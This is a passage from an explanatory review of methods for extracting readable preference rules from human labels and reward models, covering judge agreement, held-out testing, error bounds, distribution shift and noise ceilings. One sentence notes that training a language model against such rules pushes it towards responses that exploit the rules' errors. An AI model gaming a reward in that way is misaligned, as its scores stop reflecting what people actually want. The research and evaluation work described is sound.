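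Many principles from the original method rarely applied. With DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, the median principle covered 0.4% of the training pairs, or about two of 520, and was correct on all of them. Clifford and colleagues therefore tested a refined procedure, ICAI+. It tests each new principle on up to 100 training pairs and discards it if it rarely applies or does little better than chance. If the principle's accuracy is middling, typically between 55% and 65%, the discoverer is given examples that the principle got right and wrong, and rewrites the principle to fix the errors while preserving the correct results.

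The table gives averages over the 18 combinations on test pairs, in per cent. The original principles come from Inverse Constitutional AI and the refined ones from ICAI+:

| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with the language model, original | Agreement with the language model, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
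| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Ensemble of decision trees | 61.3 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| Single decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote gave different verdicts on more than a quarter of pairs, although both applied the same 30 sentences. Refining the principles reduced the disagreement to 21.6% of pairs and brought the majority vote's accuracy to within a percentage point of the language model's, a gap smaller than the margin of error. With the refined principles, replacing the opaque language model with a vote that anyone can check therefore barely reduced accuracy.

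The two figures for single rules poorly predicted the overall score. Averaged over the 18 combinations, refinement raised the mean coverage of a principle from 14% of training pairs to 51%, but the language model's accuracy rose by only one point. A principle can apply widely and still repeat what another principle contributes. A language model's built-in preferences can also compensate for narrow principles, which leaves better principles little to add.

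On PRISM, the models applying the rules may have made up for weak rules with their own judgment. A constitution from GPT-4o-mini scored 66.0% and one from DeepSeek v3.1 scored 65.7% when each was applied by the model that wrote it. The first ten principles from DeepSeek v3.1 include several about understanding the user's concern and staying in character. The first ten from GPT-4o-mini include a preference for cash-flow advice and another for not mentioning earlier recipe failures, which seem unlikely to explain people's choices in conversations about values. The two constitutions differed more when applied by a majority vote, which cannot add considerations of its own. The GPT-4o-mini constitution dropped to 60.8%, while the DeepSeek one scored 65.2%.

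The wording of the instructions may contribute. Findeis and colleagues told the judge to choose at random when no principle applied. Clifford and colleagues asked which response was "better overall" based on the principles, which lets the judge rely more on its own preferences. Their table doesn't include a result for the language model without a constitution, so readers can't tell how much of the 65.5% is due to the principles. GPT-4o's 73% on AlpacaEval suggests that the principles may add very little, at least for the stronger models.

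### When two principles conflict

With the nervous interviewee, two executors followed the same principles to opposite verdicts. When only two principles apply and they conflict, the outcome can even depend on which response is labelled A. Suppose someone asks how to keep basil fresh. Response A is a single sentence about standing the stems in a glass of water. Response B describes four methods, with an example of each. The constitution has two principles, with invented accuracies on past pairs:

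- "Select the response that provides more practical examples." (66%)
- "Select the response that is concise and to the point." (60%)

The principle about examples favours B and the principle about concision favours A, so a majority vote is tied. Clifford and colleagues break ties in favour of whichever response is labelled A, so the short answer wins, but it would have lost if the labels had been swapped. A priority vote follows the principle with the better record and picks B.

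If the annotator preferred B, the priority vote is scored as correct for choosing B and the majority vote as incorrect, although neither executor misread anything. But if the two principles err independently, their combined records give B only a 56% chance of being the preferred response.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes conflict from two other situations. Under consensus, the principles agree on a response and leave nothing to decide. Under indifference, none of them favours either response, so whoever applies them is free to choose for reasons the constitution doesn't contain. In the basil example, the majority vote would again select A under indifference, while a language model would probably choose according to its learned preferences.

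Refinement can settle some conflicts in advance. Many ICAI+ principles contain an exception, usually beginning with "unless" or "except when". Suppose "unless the user wants a quick answer" were added to the principle about examples. If the person had asked for a quick tip, that principle would no longer apply, and both executors would pick A. The exception moves a decision from the executor into the text, where people can read it and object to it. It doesn't help with the original question, which gives no sign of hurry. Someone also still has to judge what counts as wanting a quick answer.

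### Readers who disagree about a single principle

Principles can conflict, and models can also disagree about what a single principle means. Clifford and colleagues had all six models annotate the same sample of principles. For the original principles, two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both marked it as applying, they agreed 72.2% of the time on which response it favoured. The second figure was 73.0% for the refined principles, so refinement made almost no difference to how consistently different models interpreted a principle. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for the original principles, but its tables show that this figure belongs to the refined ones.)

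Part of this disagreement is noise, since a single model that annotated the same principles twice agreed with itself on only 80.5% of votes. The gap between 72.2% and 80.5% is a better estimate of how much the models differ in how they read the principles. Agreement also varied by pair of models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on 81.4% of votes for the refined principles, while pairs that included the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, agreed on about 66%.

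Newer models still disagree when they apply professionally written criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 3 Flash on 2,793 judgements about whether a research report met a single criterion. They agreed on 78.5%, for a kappa of 0.53. Kappa was highest for reports from the clearly worst system and lowest for reports from the best, so agreement on easy cases may overstate agreement on close ones.

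Long documents written by experts raise the same difficulty. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three leading models judge whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's detailed account of how its models should behave. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 67.5% to 76.8%. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. OpenAI's o3 labeled the response compliant because it contained no false statement. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled it a violation because leaving out well-established theories made the curriculum less accurate. Both are reasonable readings of a requirement to be factual. Zhang and colleagues designed their scenarios to force trade-offs between values, so everyday requests would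 probably produce fewer disagreements.

Models can disagree about how a rule applies even to everyday requests. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five models apply 56 rules to ordinary chatbot conversations. The rules were adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85%. Telling all five models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or in light of its purpose, usually reduced the disagreement. Such an instruction is in effect another rule, so anyone who publishes a constitution's score should publish the instruction too.

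A more basic problem is that the judge may barely respond to the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) kept a medical conversation and its response fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should have reversed the verdict. The judge, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for responses written by one model and 32.2% for those written by another. Some of these failures may be due to imperfect reversals, since another small model wrote them, although people checked their quality. GPT-4o's change in verdicts on the flipped AlpacaEval labels suggests that stronger judges respond much better. The test is still easy enough to run on any judge, and if a judge fails it, its verdicts can't be used to assess the rules it was given.

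### More agreement, but with whom?

Agreement between executors is not necessarily a sign of quality, so rewriting principles until the disagreements disappear may not improve them. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether such rewriting brings judges' scores closer to people's. They had five judges from three companies apply the scoring criteria of three existing benchmarks, found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and had a language model rewrite those clauses without seeing any human labels. As a control, they rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

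On SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, the rewriting led the judges to a shared reading of the criteria, as intended, but that reading was no closer to the human experts'. Agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the control rewriting produced almost none of this gain. Agreement with the experts changed by an estimated −0.007, well within the margin of error. On the other two benchmarks, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standards that Han and Kim had set in advance.

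ICAI+ did better in this respect, since practically all the agreement it added between the language model and the majority vote was on the correct answer. Calculations from its averages show that with the original principles, both were right on 49.3% of pairs, both were wrong on 24.1%, and they disagreed on 26.6%. With the refined principles, both were right on 54.3% and both were wrong on 24.1%. A likely reason is that ICAI+ rewrites principles using pairs with human labels, so its corrections bring judgements closer to people's choices, whereas Han and Kim's procedure could only bring the judges closer to one another.

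Rewriting the principles made them less dependent on the executor, but the share of pairs that both executors got wrong stayed at a quarter.

### What to report alongside a score

An accuracy of 65% is evidence about the text of a constitution only when it is compared with the accuracy obtained after changing the text and keeping everything else the same. A transparent executor strengthens this evidence because it derives each verdict from recorded votes. A wrong verdict can then be traced to the principles behind it, although the votes still depend on the annotator.

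A report on an extracted constitution should therefore include several controls:

- The same judge on the same pairs with no constitution. The difference between the two scores is the constitution's contribution, and it can be negative.
- Labels that go against the judge's taste. Arbitrary planted preferences are better than flipped labels. If the labels are flipped, the judge's inverted verdicts belong in the table as well.
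- A constitution that ought to fail, made of random candidates or taken from people with different preferences.
- At least one transparent executor, with its accuracy and its agreement with the language model.
- A second model as annotator, and a repeat run of the first to show how much of the disagreement is noise.
- Reversed principles on unchanged responses, to confirm that the judge responds to what it reads.

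Findeis and colleagues ran most of the controls that change the constitution, but did not test a transparent executor. Clifford and colleagues compared executors and annotators, but did not test the judge without a constitution. This baseline would be the easiest addition because it needs only one more run over the test pairs. For a constitution extracted from a reward model, the run would measure how often the judge agrees with the reward model without the constitution. Only agreement above that level could be attributed to the constitution.

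## Held-out tests, rare disagreements and shifted data

An extraction method that tries enough rules will find some that fit its cases by luck. If 100 rules each pick responses at random on 20 preference pairs, there is an 88% chance that at least one matches 15 or more of the 20 labels. That rule is at least 75% accurate on those pairs but will average 50% on new ones. Researchers therefore hold out some cases from every step of the extraction and measure agreement on them.

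### Training pairs and test pairs

Clifford and colleagues report accuracy on the pairs they used for extraction as well as on the held-out ones. The table gives averages over their 18 combinations of dataset and model, with accuracy in per cent and drops in percentage points:

| Executor | Training accuracy, original principles | Drop on test pairs | Training accuracy, refined principles | Drop on test pairs |
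|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 66.4 | 1.9 | 67.2 | 1.7 |
| Majority vote | 69.5 | 8.8 | 70.2 | 5.6 |
| Priority vote | 65.2 | 5.1 | 67.6 | 5.1 |
| Ensemble of decision trees | 68.8 | 7.5 | 70.4 | 5.8 |
| Single decision tree | 63.2 | 5.2 | 67.2 | 4.9 |

With the original principles, the majority vote matched 69.5% of the training labels but only 60.7% of the test labels. Its accuracy was 3 points higher than the language model's on the training data but nearly 4 points lower on the test pairs.

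The majority vote lost the most because the selection procedure adds whichever principle most improves a majority vote on the training pairs, so it picks principles that fit those pairs by chance as well as good ones. Clifford and colleagues also tried ranking the principles by their individual records. In that comparison, whose averages differ slightly from the table's, ranking lowered the majority vote's training accuracy from 70.5% to 66.8% but raised its test accuracy from 61.5% to 62.7%. The language model's score barely fell, probably because the procedure didn't select principles to suit it and much of its judgement comes from earlier training unrelated to these pairs.

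Single principles can do even worse on new pairs. The 30 principles that DeepSeek v3.1 extracted from AlpacaEval averaged 88.0% accuracy on the training pairs and 59.4% on the test pairs. More than half of them did not apply to any of the 128 test pairs.

A test set is held out only if nobody uses it to make choices. A developer who tries 50 constitutions and publishes the one with the best test score has in effect trained on the test pairs, and needs a third set to get an unbiased score. Related cases also have to stay on the same side of the split, because if one of two pairs from the same conversation is used for extraction, the other is no longer a new case.

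### How far off a test score can be

A test score is an estimate from a sample. If the observed agreement is p on N independent pairs, its standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N),

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. For an observed 66% on 65 pairs, the standard error is 5.9 points and the interval is roughly plus or minus 11 points. With an observed 65%, Clifford and colleagues' test sets of 128 and 400 pairs give about 8 and 5 points. The error shrinks only with the square root of N, so an interval of plus or minus 1 point takes about 8,700 pairs.

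Findeis and colleagues found 66% agreement when GPT-4o applied extracted constitutions to flipped AlpacaEval labels. This is an average over six runs, which ranged from 53.9% to 72.3%, but averaging may not have reduced the sampling error much because the runs probably shared their test pairs. The paper describes a new random split for each run, but GPT-4o's agreement without a constitution had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points across the runs, and new samples of 65 pairs would give about 5. If the runs did share test pairs, the wide range reflects differences between the constitutions and doesn't include the sampling error from using only 65 pairs. The 61% they found on 324 pairs is well within that sampling error.

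The formula becomes unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 test sets of 3 to 100 questions for which they knew the true accuracy. On sets of 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If 20 out of 20 answers match, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, even though the true agreement rate could be lower than 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that avoids this problem. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% for 20 matches out of 20, and from 54% to 76% for 66% agreement on 65 pairs.

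All these formulas assume independent cases. Questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together, and presumably so do preference pairs from one conversation or one annotator. If so, a hundred pairs from five people carry less information than a hundred from a hundred people, and the interval should be wider.

Comparing two rule sets pair by pair is more precise than comparing their overall scores. Suppose two rule sets disagree on 80 of 400 pairs, and one is right on 46 of these and the other on 34, a lead of 3 points. If both accuracies are near 65%, treating the scores as separate samples gives a margin of error of 6.6 points. Comparing pair by pair reduces it to 4.4, because the 320 pairs on which the rule sets agree add nothing to the difference between them. That margin is still larger than the lead, so 400 pairs are too few to establish it.

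### The rule of three

Some uses of a rule set depend on how often something rare happens, and a test may then find no disagreements at all. Let p be the true rate of disagreement. The probability that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

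When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3 / n.

If 300 tests show no disagreements, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 1%. The bound falls to one in 1,000 with 3,000 such tests, and to one in 10,000 with about 30,000. A single disagreement raises the bound to about 4.7 / n, so reaching one in 10,000 then takes about 47,000 tests. Even at that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day would produce up to 100 disagreements daily.

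No constitution extracted from human preferences comes close to zero disagreements overall, so the rule of three is more useful for narrow claims, such as "when only one response contains a threat, the rules and the model both reject it". For this claim, n is only the number of pairs in which exactly one response contains a threat, and an ordinary test set may have very few of them.

The same reasoning shows that a perfect record can be weak evidence. With DeepSeek on AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to about two training pairs and was right on both. The approximation fails for such a small n, but the exact equation gives an upper limit on the error rate of p = 1 − √0.05, or 78%. The evidence is weaker still because the method had looked for principles that fitted those pairs.

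Independence matters here too. Rewording each of 300 prompts a hundred times produces 30,000 tests, but if the model treats all versions of a prompt alike, the tests support a bound closer to 1% than to 0.01%.

### Random queries and deliberate searches

It is unrealistic to expect 30,000 tests without a disagreement from a panel of people. Labels cost money, and people disagree with one another and with themselves, so even a perfect rule set would fail to match some of their labels. A reward model gives the same pair the same scores every time, unless its scoring is random, and scoring the 60,000 responses in 30,000 pairs is a routine computing job. The executor also has to judge every pair, which takes more computing if it is a language model. Large fidelity tests are therefore practical, and the main decision is where to get the new cases.

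A developer can draw test pairs at random from a source such as logged conversations. The sample supports a statistical bound on the rate of disagreement for that source, but it cannot rule out disagreements entirely, and the bound doesn't carry over to a different source. For example, a bound from pairs generated by a language model applies only to generated pairs, which may differ from what users write.

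An alternative to random sampling is to search deliberately for disagreements. One approach is to take a pair on which the rules and the model nearly disagree, vary it, keep the variants that bring them closer to disagreement, and repeat. A single disagreement proves that the rules are not equivalent to the model, and the search can expose failures too rare for random sampling to reach. But the results can't be used to estimate how often disagreements occur, because the search deliberately selects for them, and a search that finds none shows only that this method failed to find one.

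*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a reward model's own scores to guide a search for responses that the model misjudges. The study counts how often the search succeeds, measures how readable the responses are, and has two language models check that they belong to the intended class. Without such checks, a search could return mostly gibberish, for which the rules' predictions don't matter.

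A search can also look for patterns of disagreement. He et al. applied their explainer to just 50 response pairs scored by one reward model and, after filtering, found six suspected biases, including redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and quantified uncertainty. Each can then be tested directly. For example, if a rule set never mentions prestigious language, a few hundred pairs that differ mainly in that respect will show whether the omission matters.

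Random sampling and searching work well together. If a search finds that disagreements concentrate in medical questions, the developer can sample those heavily and the rest lightly, then weight each group's disagreement rate by its share of real use. If medical questions make up 1% of use, 3,000 medical tests with no disagreements put an upper bound of about one in 100,000 on their contribution to the overall rate.

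Unlimited queries also reduce the number of human labels needed. People need to judge only the pairs on which the rules and the model disagree to show which matches human judgment more often, because pairs on which they agree add equally to both scores. Suppose the rules and the model disagree on 15% of a very large sample. Labeling 400 of those disagreements gives the difference in accuracy with an error of about 1.4 points, compared with about 3.8 points for labeling 400 pairs chosen at random.

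### Fidelity when the cases change

A held-out set normally comes from the same source as the training cases, so high fidelity there does not guarantee high fidelity on data from other sources. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) give a simple example in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*. A model decides by the feature x₂, the explanation decides by x₁, and the two features are perfectly correlated in the available data. Fidelity is 100% on any number of held-out cases. If the features become independent and each is positive half the time, fidelity drops to 50%. Similarly, a rule that favours longer answers would lose fidelity to a reward model that actually favours detailed ones if people began to write long answers with little detail.

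Their method, ROPE, was an early attempt to build explanations that survive such changes. Ordinary extraction minimises the average disagreement between the explanation E and the model B on the available cases. ROPE minimises the worst average disagreement over a set of shifts:

minimise over E: the maximum over δ of the average loss between E(x + δ) and B(x + δ).

Each shift δ changes the features by limited amounts, and a cap on the total change favours shifts that affect only a few features. Finding the single shift that maximises the loss across all cases is hard, so ROPE takes the worst shift for each case separately, which may overstate the maximum loss but never understates it. To build rules, ROPE samples some shifts at random and counts a rule as wrong on a case if the model's prediction contradicts it under any of them.

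Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on records of defendants on bail in two states, pupils in two school districts and patients in two counties. They built explanations of a neural network from one group and applied them to the other. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, combine simple models that each fit the network near one case, and MUSE produces a rule set. The table gives fidelity in per cent, on the training group and then on the other group:

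| Method | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79 → 64 | 68 → 57 | 81 → 69 |
| SHAP | 76 → 66 | 67 → 59 | 83 → 68 |
| MUSE | 75 → 59 | 66 → 51 | 79 → 61 |
| ROPE, one weighted formula | 61 → 59 | 57 → 57 | 70 → 68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 64 → 61 | 65 → 63 | 73 → 69 |
| ROPE, several weighted formulas | 79 → 74 | 70 → 69 | 82 → 76 |
| ROPE, several rule sets | 82 → 77 | 73 → 71 | 84 → 78 |

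The three older methods lost between 8 and 18 points, and ROPE lost at most 6. On the bail data, a single ROPE rule set was 11 points less faithful than MUSE on the training group and 2 points more faithful on the other group.

However, the first figure in each cell comes from the cases used to build the explanation, so the drop combines overfitting with shift. The majority vote on Clifford and colleagues' original principles lost almost 9 points even without a change of source. Separating the two effects requires a third measurement, on held-out cases from the training group. The drop from the training cases to these held-out cases is due to overfitting, and any further drop on the other group is due to the shift.

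ROPE also requires numerical features, such as age or number of arrests, so that a small shift has a clear meaning. Raw text doesn't have such features.

### Fidelity and accuracy can part ways

Fidelity can also hold steady under shift while the thing people care about changes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income distribution, and fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. Fidelity here is R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the formula reproduces. The errors are root mean squared errors against the true prices, so lower is better:

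| Part of the income distribution | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Formula's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity fell sharply in the low-income tail, even though the formula's error was smaller there than in the middle. In the high-income tail, fidelity was the same as in the middle, but the formula predicted better than the network, whereas in the middle it was clearly worse. Someone who monitored only fidelity would have flagged the low incomes and missed the high ones, where the network's predictions were much worse than in the middle.

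Eshbaugh attributes the collapse to the network behaving less linearly at low incomes, but it may also be that the predicted prices vary less in that group. R² depends on the squared gap between formula and network relative to the spread of the network's outputs, so a smaller spread lowers R² even if the gap stays the same. Reporting the gap itself would distinguish the two explanations.

### Four shifts that matter for preference rules

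Preference rules are likely to be applied to new topics, reworded text, responses from new language models, and new groups of people. Each of these four changes needs its own test. Training a language model to score well under the rules causes a further shift, towards responses that exploit the rules' errors.

The natural test for new topics is to extract rules from every topic but one, measure fidelity and accuracy on the omitted topic, and repeat for each topic. Both measures are likely to fall on the omitted topic, because the features that predict preferences can differ between topics. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for surface features that predict the preferred response in RewardBench 2, a benchmark with six subsets, and found that they varied by subset. In the safety subset, an apologetic refusal predicted the label perfectly whenever it appeared. Markdown headers mattered most for factual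 questions, and in mathematics, an opening in the style of a teacher mattered more than correctness. Rules extracted from the safety subset would therefore be of little use for mathematics.

Rewording responses without changing their meaning should not change the verdict. To test this, an evaluator can rephrase both responses and measure how often the model's verdict flips, how often the rules' verdict flips, and how far fidelity falls. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such transformations to RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, and tested ten leading reward models. Of the seven that output scores, the one with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. In a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves, paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 5 points on ordinary chat and 12 on safety questions. A language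 model wrote the paraphrases, so some of the drop may come from small changes in meaning.

One of their transformations reproduces the x₁ and x₂ example in real data. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct response always puts its final answer in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a leading model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The rule "choose the boxed answer" would be 100% accurate on any held-out sample of the original pairs and 0% accurate after the swap.

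Models that agree on familiar cases can also disagree when the wording changes. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared an explicit reward model with an implicit one, which derives its scores from a language model's own word probabilities. On cases like those in training, their accuracies were 98% and 97%, so they agreed on at least 95% of pairs. On reworded cases, the accuracies were 92% and 52%, so they agreed on at most 60%. If one had been a rule set extracted from the other, an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this disagreement. In a different subject area, both were close to chance, at 56% and 52%. Even rules that matched people's judgments perfectly would have had a fidelity of only 52% to the implicit model there, so a test under shift should report accuracy alongside fidelity.

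Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this weakness, as *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also found for models that judge robots' behaviour. Some were accurate on average but gave different judgements when the same instruction was reworded, and others were consistent but systematically wrong.

Responses from a new language model differ in style from earlier ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five high-quality reward models were biased towards the styles of particular language models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models chose the more structured response 89.5% of the time, and that they diverged especially from human judgements on vagueness and jargon. A rule such as "prefer the response with a clear structure" may do well while only some language models structure their answers. Once all of them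 do, the rule can't distinguish between their responses, and its coverage falls even if its accuracy on the remaining pairs doesn't. An evaluator can test for this by leaving out every pair that contains a response from one language model, extracting the rules from the rest, and applying them to the omitted pairs, with coverage reported separately from accuracy. PRISM suits this test because it has responses from 21 language models.

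A new group of people affects accuracy first, because the reward model's verdict on a given pair doesn't depend on who reads it. Findeis and colleagues used three datasets to test the principle of preferring neutrality over information. On AlpacaEval, it applied to only about 14 pairs, too few to judge it by. Among the pairs to which it applied on the other two datasets, it matched 58% of the labels on PRISM (about 3,500 pairs) and 41% on Chatbot Arena (about 500 pairs). Sampling error cannot explain this reversal with that many pairs. The difference in people may not explain it either, because PRISM and Chatbot Arena also differ in their topics and language models.

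Their constitutions for individual users show the opposite problem. On one user's 12 labels, that user's constitution scored 93% and another user's scored 83%, a gap of little more than one pair. A convincing test would keep the responses fixed, have a second group of people label the same pairs, and apply the same rules to both sets of labels. If only existing data is available, it should be split by person, so that nobody's choices appear in both the training and test pairs.

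## The size and contents of the unexplained residual

If a rule set matches 66% of people's choices on new preference pairs, the other 34% is its residual. No predictor could eliminate all of it, because people disagree with one another about many pairs and sometimes change their own answers. The accuracy figure alone therefore doesn't show whether 66% is close to the best possible score or far below it.

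### The completeness formula

An accuracy of 55% would be a striking success for predicting whether a stock will rise, and a very poor result for predicting the motion of a planet. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this contrast to introduce a measure that divides the improvement a theory makes by the improvement that was possible:

completeness = (E_naive − E_rules) / (E_naive − E_best).

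E_naive is the error of a crude baseline, E_rules is the error of the theory or rule set, and E_best is the lowest error any predictor could reach with the same information. If a coin toss matches 50% of labels, the rules match 66% and the best predictor matches 75%, the errors are 0.50, 0.34 and 0.25. Completeness is then (0.50 − 0.34) / (0.50 − 0.25) = 64%.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the formula to theories from economics. The errors here are mean squared errors:

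| What the theory predicts | Theory | Naive error | Theory's error | Best achievable error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value people put on a gamble | Expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| The value people put on a gamble | Cumulative prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| The last of eight coin flips that people make up | The better of two published models | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

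Prospect theory still makes large errors, because different people value the same gamble differently. But no formula that uses only the prizes and their probabilities could do much better, so further progress needs new information, such as who is choosing. The model of invented coin flips is in the opposite position. It leaves most of the pattern in the existing information unused, and better rules could capture it. (A high figure is less impressive if the theory is flexible enough to fit almost any data.)

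Completeness also depends on the cases used to measure it. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a theory of how people play a game they have never seen before. Its predictions were wrong 49% of the time on one group of games and 44% on another, but its completeness was almost the same (68% and 67%) because the second group was easier to predict. Its completeness was 97% on games where the predicted move is far better than the alternatives against a random opponent. A collection of preference pairs with one obviously better response would probably inflate a rule set's completeness in the same way.

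### Choosing the two ends of the scale

The baseline should be a predictor that nobody would regard as an achievement. For shuffled preference pairs, it is usually a coin toss, but a crude rule such as "choose the longer response" is a stricter choice. If this length rule matches 60% of labels in the example above, using it as the baseline lowers the completeness of the extracted rules from 64% to 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%. The stricter figure is more informative for judging whether the extracted rules contain anything beyond a preference for length.

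Weak theories gain the most completeness from a lenient baseline. In a second analysis of gambles, Fudenberg and colleagues report the naive error as 91.13 in one table and 104.17 in the next. Expected utility is 12% complete with the lower figure and 36% complete with the higher, while prospect theory stays at about 95–96%.

The other end of the scale, the lowest achievable error, is harder to estimate. Fudenberg and colleagues use table lookup, which predicts the usual answer to each distinct case in the training data. This method needs many answers per case. Their coin-flip data has 128 possible openings and more than 160 invented sequences for each. With only a tenth of the data, the lookup table's error was 0.2592, worse than the naive 0.25.

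Nearly every preference pair is unique, so researchers can't use table lookup to estimate the error of the best possible predictor, and they use a trained reward model as a stand-in. The reward model's error is at least as high as the best possible predictor's, apart from sampling error, so completeness measured against it tends to be too high. In the economic games, for example, an ensemble of decision trees had an error of 0.45 on the first group, compared with 0.41 for table lookup. Using the trees as the stand-in would have raised the theory's completeness from 68% to 81%. Rules can score above 100% if they are more accurate than the stand-in.

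None of this arises when the rules are compared with the reward model's outputs. A reward model that always gives the same input the same score can in principle be predicted perfectly, so E_best is zero. With a coin toss as the baseline, completeness is 2 × fidelity − 1, which equals Cohen's kappa when the pairs are balanced.

### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling gives a separate check on the stand-in. If a fraction q of people prefer the more popular response in a pair, a predictor that sees only the pair can't be right more than a fraction q of the time. The ceiling for a dataset is the average of q over its pairs.

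Two independent labels per pair are enough for a rough estimate. On a single pair, two randomly chosen people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Write r for the average of this over all pairs. If every pair has the same q, then

ceiling = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2.

With an agreement rate of r = 0.75, the formula gives a ceiling of 85%. But people could also reach 75% agreement by being unanimous about half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, in which case the ceiling is only 75%. In general, the ceiling lies between r and the value from the formula. More labels per pair would narrow this range, and AlpacaEval, which has four, is better suited to this than most datasets.

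The formula also works for one person asked twice, with q as the share of occasions on which they give their usual answer. The resulting ceiling is usually higher and applies to predictors that have information about who is choosing.

### How often people reverse their own moral judgments

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the dilemmas came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details in varying order. Three of the six were controversial:

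| Dilemma | Share of answers for the more popular patient | Average share of a person's answers that match their usual one |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |
| Three uncontroversial dilemmas | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |

On the controversial dilemmas, a predictor given only the two patients could be right at most 62.7% of the time on average. Adding each participant's usual answer would raise that to 86.7%. So of the 37 percentage points that look like noise when participants aren't distinguished, about 24 come from stable differences between people and about 13 from people departing from their own usual answers. The 86.7% figure is slightly too high because it is calculated on the same answers used to determine each person's usual answer.

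Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients described by eight features, including dependents, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the dilemma. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 8% to 20% of participants changed their answer to a different kind of problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice a few people to save more.

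A departure rate understates how often two answers from the same person will conflict. Someone who departs from their usual answer 14% of the time will contradict themselves on 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of repeated questions. Researchers who report a reversal rate should therefore state whether they counted departures from the usual answer or conflicts between two answers.

Instability also makes people harder to model. Keswani and colleagues found that prediction error was 5% to 16% higher for participants who were unstable in both their answers and their apparent decision process than for those who were stable in both. But a changed answer isn't always noise. The models fitted to some participants' choices came to depend on fewer features as the sessions went on, while other participants' changes looked random. Those whose models became simpler may have worked out what matters, or they may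 have grown tired of reading eight facts about each patient.

Interviews give clearer evidence of real changes of mind. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which also concerns kidney allocation, four participants, while explaining their reasoning, changed their view of whether a feature was relevant. Two of them did so when the interviewer asked why a patient's dependents should matter.

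A noise ceiling based on repeated questions treats every changed answer as error. Asking three or more times helps to distinguish changes of mind from close choices. Someone who answers A, B, B, B has probably changed their mind, so the later answer is the better target for a rule set. If the answers are A, B, A, B, the person probably finds the choice close, and a rule's score should not depend on which answer it matches.

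### A few readable features against a reward model

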